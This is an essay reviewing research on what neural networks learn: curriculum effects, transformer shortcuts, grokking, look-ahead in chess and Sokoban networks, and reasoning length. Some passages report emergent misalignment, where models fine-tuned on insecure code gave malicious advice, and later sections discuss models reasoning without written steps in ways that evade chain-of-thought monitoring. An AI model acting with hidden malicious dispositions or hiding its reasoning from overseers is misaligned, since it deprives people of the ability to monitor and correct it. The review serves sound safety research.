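A simple solution learned early may be hard to replace. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues had 207 people sort pictures of bugs into "good" and "bad". The bugs varied in three features, which gave eight kinds. One feature was enough to sort six kinds correctly, and the other two kinds were exceptions. The researchers also trained a small network for each person on the same sequence of 240 trials.

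When the exceptions appeared at a steady rate throughout, nearly half the people were following the one-feature rule by the third of five blocks, but only a quarter had also learned the exceptions. The order of training greatly affected how many people had learned both the rule and the exceptions by the end.

| Order of training | People who learned the rule and exceptions | Networks that did |
|---|---|---|
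| Exceptions become more common | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Exceptions appear at a steady rate | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Exceptions become less common | 19.4% | 29.2% |

Rubruck and colleagues chose the networks' settings to match people's average accuracy, so some of the resemblance between the networks and people results from that choice. They propose that learners stop representing features that seem irrelevant, which makes it hard to learn later that those features matter. When a feature produces almost no activity in the networks, training has almost no signal to strengthen. Introducing exceptions gradually helps bring the neglected features back.

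This experiment is relevant to Ngo's idea of conservatism because what a network learns early affects the solution it ends up with, even when the overall mix of examples is the same. Simplicity also favours a rule here, because "sort by wing shape" is shorter than the correct answer and doesn't rank outcomes.

### Shallow shortcuts

A preference for short solutions can conflict with a preference for shallow ones. To check whether a string has an odd number of ones, a program can keep a single bit and flip it whenever it reads a one. The program is short, but it takes 100 steps to read 100 bits. A six-layer transformer has far too few sequential steps to run this program in one pass.

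Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that a shallow network can correctly work out the final state of a process that has a fixed number of possible states and changes state with each input. The network can work out what each pair of inputs would do to any starting state, then combine the pairs into fours, the fours into eights and so on, rather than following the state from one input to the next. Seven rounds are enough for 100 inputs. For many processes, the number of layers needn't grow with the length of the input at all.

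One of their examples is a robot that moves left and right along a line with a wall at each end. A two-layer network can find the robot's position after any number of moves by finding the last time it was at a wall and counting its moves since then. The researchers found components in a trained network that picked out when the robot was at a wall.

They trained transformers with between 1 and 16 layers on 19 such processes, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every process, the best of 20 runs predicted the states with more than 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. But training was unstable, and many runs did much worse.

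The shortcuts were less accurate on unfamiliar inputs. In the odd-or-even task, the transformers seemed to count the ones and then look up whether the total was odd. In 100 random bits, the number of ones is between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time, and a million such strings will almost certainly include none with 80 or more. A network that learns the answer separately for each total would therefore have no examples from which to learn the answer for 80. The transformers' accuracy fell as the proportion of ones moved away from half, and fell sharply on longer strings. Recurrent networks, which can track the state step by step, stayed perfectly accurate in both tests.

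So training found a shallow solution that was longer and less reliable than the step-by-step program. This is weak evidence that training prefers shallow solutions, because the transformers couldn't have run 100 steps in sequence. The step-by-step program was unavailable to them, just as slow programs are under a hard cap on running time.

A better test uses a network that could learn either a shortcut or a step-by-step solution. *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer–RNN Hybrids* (2025) combined a transformer with a recurrent network. The hybrids still tended to adopt shortcuts, which made them perform worse on longer sequences. Training the transformer's attention (the part that compares different positions in the input) later than the rest improved the results. Timing may therefore explain the shortcuts better than a preference for fewer steps. If a shortcut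 is quicker to learn, little error remains for training to correct by the time the step-by-step solution could develop.

Language models use shallow methods too. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trained models to predict where objects would end up after a series of rearrangements. Some models combined the moves in groups, much as Liu and colleagues had described. Others first used an easy test to rule out some of the possible final arrangements, then combined the moves.

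### One procedure or one for each length?

A transformer can get around its depth limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. Liu and colleagues used this method on the odd-or-even task, and also trained the transformers to attend mostly to recent steps, which together let them handle longer strings. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that ordinary training can teach a one-layer transformer to track states by writing out its steps. How far the skill extends to longer problems depends on the mathematical structure of the task.

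But having enough steps doesn't ensure that a network learns one procedure for every length. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, tested this with more than 200,000 training runs. They first found the smallest number of examples a network needed to learn a task at each length separately. Then they found how many it needed to learn all the lengths together, and calculated a sharing factor:

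κ = (examples needed for each length separately, added up) / (examples needed for all lengths together)

If κ is well above 1, training at one length helps with the others, which suggests that the network uses one procedure for all of them. If κ is about 1, the network seems to learn a separate solution for each length. If κ is below 1, the solutions interfere with each other.

When the task was to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 5, recurrent networks had sharing factors well above 1 in the formats that suited them, meaning that one network trained on all lengths needed far fewer examples than separate networks for each length combined. Transformers had factors of about 1 or less in every format. When they wrote out their steps after reading the input, the factor was 0.28, so one transformer needed about three and a half times as many examples as the separate ones combined.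 Networks with high sharing factors also tended to handle lengths they had never seen.

When trained only on the final answers for strings of up to 10 bits, a six-layer transformer needed 549 examples to learn the odd-or-even task, while a single-layer recurrent network needed 21. With strings of up to 20 bits, the recurrent network needed 64 examples, but the transformer never learned the task.

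A network's architecture matters more here than the length of the solution in an ordinary programming language. The rule "flip the bit at each 1" is very short, and a recurrent network learns it easily because it applies the same weights at every step. A standard transformer needs a separate copy of the step in each layer. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) found that recurrence greatly extended the lengths a network could handle if the inputs were in a suitable form, while making fixed-depth transformers larger helped much less. Even so, the recurrent networks' accuracy fell to near chance on much longer sequences.

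None of these networks had to choose an action, so none had stored moves or an outcome goal. They had to predict the result of a series of changes, which a planner also needs to do to compare its options. A planner that relied on shortcuts could have a clear goal and still make bad predictions whenever a plan was longer than those it had trained on.

### From memorised answers to a general procedure

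Some networks memorise their training examples, fail on new ones, and then start getting the new ones right after much more training on the same data. Researchers call this late improvement grokking. A common test is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. If the clock has 113 hours, 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on the rest.

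Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the change to the size of the weights. In their experiments, training tries to minimise

prediction error + (α / 2) × (the sum of the squared weights)

The second term is called weight decay, and α sets its strength. A network that already gives the right answers can reduce its prediction error further by becoming more confident, but this usually takes larger weights. Varma and colleagues use "circuit" for any mechanism inside a network that produces answers, and they call one circuit more efficient than another if it reaches the same confidence with smaller weights.

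On their account, a circuit that memorises answers develops first because it is quicker to learn, while a general circuit that does the addition develops slowly alongside it. If the general circuit is more efficient, training can keep reducing the total by strengthening it and weakening the memorising one, even after the network gets every training example right. In a simplified simulation, the late improvement disappeared when the general circuit was less efficient, and there was no delay when both circuits were equally quick to learn.

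The number of training examples determines which circuit is more efficient. The memorising circuit has to store each new example, while the general circuit already handles it. The memorising circuit therefore needs smaller weights than the general one when there are very few examples, but larger weights when there are many. The critical dataset size is the number of examples at which both circuits need weights of the same size.

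To check this, the researchers trained some networks on sums with random answers, which a network can only memorise. They trained others on enough correct sums to produce the general circuit. To reach a given level of confidence, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the number of examples grew, but those with the general circuit did not.

The theory also predicted that a network could lose the ability to solve sums it had already learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the sums until they were perfect, then continued training on only a small subset. If the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other sums fell to nearly zero. This happened at almost the same subset size whatever the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicted, because weight decay penalises both circuits alike.

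They also looked for networks that would end up with a mixture. They ran 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, slightly more than their estimate of the critical size. At least six finished with middling accuracy on new sums, including one that got 83% right. Many others stayed at a middling level for a long time before generalising fully.

For this task, the point where one procedure replaces many stored cases is probably a little below 1,500 examples, or about 12% of all possible sums. This is the closest measured equivalent of the point where the grid robot's planner and map together become shorter than its move table, at about 510 cells.

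The comparison has limits. The size of a network's weights isn't the same as its description length. The robot's planner is also slower than its table, whereas both circuits run in the same one-layer network and take the same time. Grokking therefore shows what happens when training favours economical solutions without also favouring fast ones. Finally, the general circuit does arithmetic by treating numbers much like angles around a circle, and it doesn't predict the results of actions or prefer some results to others.

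Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because grokking also happens without it, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar effect. Teney and colleagues eliminated the delay by changing the activation function, so the delay also depends on how well a network's design suits the task. In more realistic training, Varma and colleagues expect many circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies, which would make a sudden switch less likely. A model with hundreds of overlapping drives might gradually replace some of them and keep the rest.

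### Narrow training with broad effects

The collapse on small subsets shows that narrow training can destroy a general solution. But fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, sometimes produces general changes in behaviour from narrow training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure computer code without telling the user. Some of the models then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers named emergent misalignment.

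Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues later investigated why a model would learn something much broader than its training examples. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, which ordinarily made them behave badly in general. They could also produce models that gave bad advice only about medicine, by adding a penalty for changing the models' answers on other subjects. The general solution fitted the training examples better than this narrow one for a given size of change to the weights. Random disturbances to the weights also harmed the general solution's performance on those examples less.

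This resembles the comparison between circuits in grokking, except that a network learning addition has to build the general circuit from scratch, while a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about harmful behaviour. Fine-tuning may only have to strengthen something the model already represents, much as Carlsmith suggests that a goal could point to an existing concept. Restricting the harmful behaviour to medicine would then require additional learning.

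Experiments with much smaller networks also suggest that what a network has already learned can matter more than a general preference for simplicity. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) gave recurrent networks practice at learning artificial languages, such as one whose strings are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Practice on mostly complex languages worked as well as practice on mostly simple ones, which challenges the earlier view that practice on simple languages taught networks to prefer simple explanations. A single well-chosen language could help as much as 5,000. The networks seemed to have acquired reusable parts, such as a counter, and the benefit disappeared in a type of network that can't develop one.

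Of these cases, emergent misalignment bears most directly on how an agent's values change, because training produces a broad disposition rather than a narrow one that fits the same examples. But the broad disposition needn't be an outcome goal. A model could follow a rule about how to respond, such as "answer as a malicious person would", or it could choose its answers to bring about harm. Both would produce bad advice on many subjects. They would differ if the usual bad answer happened to help the user, because only a model that was trying to cause harm would have a reason to answer differently.

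## Do trained networks look ahead, and does more thinking time change what they do?

Researchers can rarely tell from behaviour alone whether a network is following a rule or pursuing an outcome, so they also examine what happens inside it. Board games suit this work because we already know what planning in them involves.

Finding a representation of a future move inside a network shows that the network looks ahead, but not that it compares alternatives, as search requires. Showing that it has an outcome goal takes still more evidence. Ideally, researchers would change how the network ranks results and check whether its moves change too.

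### Future moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Normally the network suggests moves and a separate program searches through the moves that might follow. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network receives one position, passes it once through 15 layers and outputs a probability for each legal move.

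They wanted positions where general principles wouldn't be enough. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela could solve but a weaker version of the network couldn't. In one example, White gives up a knight, Black takes it, and White checkmates with a rook on the third move, counting each player's turn as a move.

Leela stores separate internal values for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could alter one square's values at a time. They made a second version of each position with a small change, such as an extra piece, that affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied a single square's values from the changed position into Leela's calculation for the original. At layer 10, copying the values for the square where the third move lands had an average effect large enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50%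 to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential other square would have cut it only to about 37%.

The researchers also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. The component has 4,096 connections between squares, and removing only the connection that carries this information did far more damage than removing the other 4,095 together. Finally, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a network's internal values, and it identified the third move 92% of the time.

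This is strong evidence of look-ahead, because interfering with the future move changed the present one. It is weaker evidence of search, because the tests followed only the best line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined 609 puzzles for signs that Leela considers more than one line. Interfering with the squares in one line often made the network choose the other, as we would expect if it had considered both. Cruz also found traces of the seventh move (the player's fourth), although the probe's accuracy there was low.

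Leela doesn't seem to use one search procedure everywhere. The component that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. In some other kinds of puzzle, Cruz found no single component with a strong effect. The network may have separate look-ahead methods for different common tactical patterns.

Leela's closest equivalent to an outcome goal is a second output that predicts who will win. This prediction ranks positions by expected result, and the external search program uses it to choose between lines of play. But the network's move output doesn't use this prediction as an input. Both outputs are computed from the same internal activations, so the network could look ahead along a promising line without explicitly ranking the positions where the lines end.

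### When caution overrides the winning move

Leela can also favour the winning move in an earlier layer and then play a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reads out the move that the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. The switch away from the winning move occurred in many puzzles, even though Leela's play improved with depth and the last three layers added about 1,150 rating points.

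Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", using much the same criteria that gave 23,601 solved ones. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles required a sacrifice, and in 68% of them the network played a quiet move instead. Nearly half ended in checkmate. When the researchers repeated the earlier tests on them, the results were similar to those for solved puzzles, so the look-ahead was still working. In 97% of cases, the network's own win prediction was also higher after the correct move than after the move it chose.

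The later layers increasingly favoured safe play. To test whether this preference caused the mistakes, the researchers shifted the network's internal values so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129, so caution sometimes helps.

Leela's network was not trained to make these mistakes. It learns to copy how often its search program visits each move, and when the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received an average of 93% of the visits. They suggest that caution works well in the positions Leela trained on and carries over to rare ones where it doesn't. The overtrained rat that keeps pressing for unwanted food is similar, because a stored response controls what it does even though it can still choose by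 outcome. A network can therefore contain both look-ahead and rules, and we can't tell which will decide the move just from finding the look-ahead.

### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a small walled area. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner may make the level impossible to finish. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, like planning with a list of yes-or-no facts.

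*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes. Its designers gave it no world model or search program. Its recurrent network has a memory laid out like the board, which it updates three times before each move. It learned from reward over 250 million steps.

The researchers trained probes to read two predictions from the part of the memory for each square: the direction from which the agent would next enter the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. When drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

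To test whether the agent used these routes, the researchers built 400 levels that each offered a short route and a long one. In 200 levels the choice was how to reach the boxes, and in the other 200 it was how to push a box to its target. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers altered its memory to mark the squares on the short route as ones it would never use, and added an arrow at the start of the long route. They counted a success when the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made random changes of a similar size.

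| Layer changed | Agent took the long path | After random changes | Box took the long route | After random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plans therefore help cause the moves. The agent also seems to evaluate them. In some levels, its memory first contained a direct route that was impossible and then a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before it began, its plans improved over the 15 extra memory updates. In snapshots from training, the agent began to solve more levels when given extra time at about the same stage as these plans developed.

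*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of how a Sokoban network plans. The network's weights encode how each action changes a position, which is part of a world model. The network uses these weights to extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Where a route meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it.

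The grid robot's marking program also works backwards from a destination, but a designer wrote it, whereas training produced the Sokoban agents' program from reward alone. Of the systems here, the Sokoban agents come closest to the mesa-optimizers that Hubinger and colleagues describe. They also have memory and repeated computation, which are expected to favour search. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a network with a more ordinary design, but leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

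The evidence for an outcome goal is less direct. The experiments changed the route to a target without changing what the network treated as a target. Target squares are part of its input, so "get the boxes onto the targets" might be represented in the network only as a tendency to start routes from those squares. Even that tendency would make the network flexible, and Bush and colleagues show it planning in levels with extra boxes and targets, and in levels where walls appear and disappear. A more direct test would be to make the network treat an empty square as a target and see whether it plans a route there.

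### Strong chess and correct sums without a search program

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to imitate Stockfish, a leading chess engine that searches many moves ahead. The training data came from 10 million games, with about 15 billion Stockfish evaluations. The resulting player does no explicit search, but it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the chess site Lichess.

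This is caching on a huge scale, but the network must store something more general than a table of answers. The largest network has 270 million parameters, about one for every 55 evaluations in its training data, and most games soon reach positions that were not in that data. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that perfect imitation of Stockfish is still out of reach.

"Without explicit search" means only that no outside program searches through moves for the network, so this result doesn't show that good chess requires no planning, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. Jenner and colleagues studied Leela's network, also without outside search, and found look-ahead inside it. They also report that this network on its own is at least as strong as the transformer. Strong play is therefore compatible with internal look-ahead, and finding out whether the transformer looks ahead would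 require examining its internal activity.

It is equally uncertain whether the network has an outcome goal. Ruoss and colleagues trained some versions to predict the value of each move. A player can use these predictions by picking the move with the highest value, as the model-free strategy does in the two-step task. The values summarise results that Stockfish has already worked out, so the network can prefer winning moves without representing the position that makes them winning.

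Language models provide a clearer example of many small rules taking the place of a procedure. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) attributes their arithmetic to a "bag of heuristics". It links individual neurons to simple patterns; one neuron, for example, responds to results between 4 and 6. Suppose a model has to calculate 47 + 38. One group of neurons could favour answers in the eighties and another could favour answers ending in 5. Both groups would then support 85, although neither can do the sum alone.

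Grokking experiments showed that small networks trained only on addition can develop a general procedure. A language model has much more to learn, and rough patterns may be good enough for the sums it is usually given. Its answers can therefore look like the product of a short algorithm when it has stored something longer and less orderly. Arithmetic gives no evidence for or against outcome goals, because the model doesn't have to choose between results.

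### What written reasoning adds

Many language models now write out reasoning before they answer. This raises the limit on serial depth, the number of computing steps that must happen one after another. A network with 100 layers can take about 100 such steps to produce one token. If it writes 1,000 tokens and uses each to produce the next, it can take up to about 100,000 steps.

Each token requires another pass through the network, so the computation needed for thinking in text grows in proportion to its length. This resembles a linear penalty on running time more than the logarithmic one in Levin's measure. A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities can also carry at most about 17 bits, far less than the network's internal values hold.

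Developers can make up for less stored knowledge with more thinking time. *monitoring monitorability* finds that a smaller language model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons less, although the smaller model then uses more computation overall. This is the same tradeoff as choosing between a short, slow program and a long, fast one.

#### Penalties on length

Suppose developers give a model 1 point for a correct answer and deduct points for the tokens it writes. On a certain kind of problem, the model is right 60% of the time if it answers at once, 80% after 1,000 tokens and 90% after 4,000. Its average reward would be:

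| Deduction per 1,000 tokens | Answer at once | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.30 |

With a deduction of 0.02, training favours the longest reasoning. At 0.10 it favours the shorter reasoning, and at 0.30 it favours no reasoning. On an easy problem, where the model is right 95% of the time without reasoning, even the 0.10 deduction would outweigh any gain from 1,000 tokens. A well-trained model should therefore reason only when doing so improves its accuracy enough to outweigh the deduction, much as people in the two-step experiments planned more when planning earned them more.

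The penalty applies only to written tokens, not to computation inside the layers, so it rewards a model for moving work out of the text and into its weights. If further training raised the accuracy of immediate answers from 60% to 75%, answering at once would score higher than reasoning at the 0.10 deduction. Training would then favor dropping the written reasoning, even though using 4,000 tokens would still give more correct answers.

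#### Moving results into the weights

Training can transfer the results of reasoning to the weights in more than one way. Sandmann and colleagues describe a reasoning model as guiding a search through possible chains of reasoning. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers strengthens the chains that succeed. If only one attempt in ten works at first, the model can learn to start with the kind that works. The weights then store the choice of approach, but the model may still have to write out each step.

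Developers could instead train a model on the final answers without the reasoning, so the model would have to produce each answer in a single pass. Leela's network is trained in a similar way. It learns to match how often the search program examined each move, but its training data doesn't include the lines that the program explored.

Leela shows that this kind of training can produce a smaller search inside the network, not just stored responses. Chess has too many positions for a network to store an answer to each, so learning to look a few moves ahead may be an efficient way to reproduce the results. The network also learned general caution from the same training, and the forgotten puzzles show that this caution sometimes overrides what it finds by looking ahead.

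Some results may not transfer at all. If Allender and colleagues' assumption about PSPACE holds, no amount of training could make a small network respond well in the worlds they constructed.

### Hard problems with no visible working

Language models increasingly solve hard problems without writing any reasoning first. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes this among the trends that make monitoring harder. According to estimates in 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, without written working. The best earlier model the institute tested could solve problems that take those students about 6 minutes.

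Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues ran a broader set of tests in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They gave 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, questions from 43 benchmarks and prevented them from reasoning in writing. GPT-5.5 was right half the time on questions that take people about 3 minutes. That length had doubled roughly every year since 2019, though the doubling time could plausibly be anywhere from 167 to 691 days.

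These figures aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different tasks and compared the models with different people. Still, a rise from 6 minutes to 40 would take nearly three years at one doubling a year, so GPT-6 Astra's result in mathematics is far above the earlier trend.

We can't infer how many steps a model takes from how long a person takes to solve the same problem. A student may spend most of the 40 minutes on approaches that fail. A model trained on many similar problems might recognise the right approach at once and finish in a few steps. In that case, training would have cached the results of earlier search. But the model might also compare several approaches within its layers, which would be hidden search. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their tests include some factual recall, though many of the questions require reasoning.

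OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models reason better without written steps if their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some changes in architecture also help. The link with perplexity fits either explanation, because a model could predict text better by storing more knowledge or by learning better internal procedures.

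The effect of architecture may be more informative. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) uses the example of GPT-6 Astra, which is reportedly a looped transformer. Such a network sends its internal values through the same layers several times, so it can take more steps in sequence without writing anything or storing a new copy of each step. If GPT-6 Astra does work this way, some of the jump from 6 minutes to 40 may come from extra computation that nobody can read. This would still not show that the model uses the extra steps to compare options.

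A better test would use problems whose answers can't already be in the weights. Researchers could invent a set of facts and ask questions that take two, four or eight steps to answer, with each step depending on the one before. If the model succeeded on short chains but failed beyond a certain length, it would probably be limited by sequential computation rather than missing knowledge. Researchers could then change its internal activations, as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela, to find out whether it considered alternatives.

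Given the present evidence, I think caching and hidden computation probably both contribute. Leela's network learned to look ahead by imitating a search program, so the two explanations are compatible in that case. It is less clear how much a language model could do with this ability. Ward and colleagues think 3 minutes of human-equivalent reasoning might be enough to decide whether to comply with an instruction, but probably not for complicated long-term plans to gain power.

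### Does more reasoning lead to choices based on outcomes?

In chess, extra computation moves Leela's choice from a cautious default to the move with the better result. If the full engine examines only a single position, it plays the network's first choice. Sandmann and colleagues found that with enough search, it solves the forgotten puzzles and plays the winning sacrifice. But this engine ranks positions by expected result because its designers built it that way.

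A language model's written reasoning has no such built-in ranking. The model can use extra tokens to predict who will benefit from an action, or to work out which rule applies and whether there is an exception, which may make it follow its rules more carefully. More thinking could therefore strengthen either outcome-based or rule-based choices, depending on what training taught the model to think about.

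*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) examines the related question of whether models reason morally from consequences or from duties. The answer wouldn't by itself tell us the effect of giving a model more time, since it might reason from duties however long it thinks. A model's stated reasons might also differ from what determined its choice. In Leela, even the correct answer can be present inside the network without reaching the output.

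To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers would need to give the same model the same dilemmas with different limits on its reasoning. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one isn't enough, because their training also differs. In each dilemma, following the rule and getting the better outcome would have to require different actions. At least some of the dilemmas should require the model to work out the consequences, unlike the trolley problems psychologists give people, which state them.

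None of the experiments above meets these conditions. Ward and colleagues varied the models and prevented written reasoning, but they measured whether answers were correct. The AISI and OpenAI findings on unwritten reasoning also concern what models can solve. These studies therefore don't show whether reasoning moves a model towards rules or towards outcomes, or how far.

The proposed experiment could also help distinguish between Ngo's two explanations for why rules persist. If speed is the reason, a higher limit on reasoning should change the model's choices most when the consequences are hard to work out. The higher limit should make little difference if conservatism is the reason, even when the model predicts the consequences correctly.
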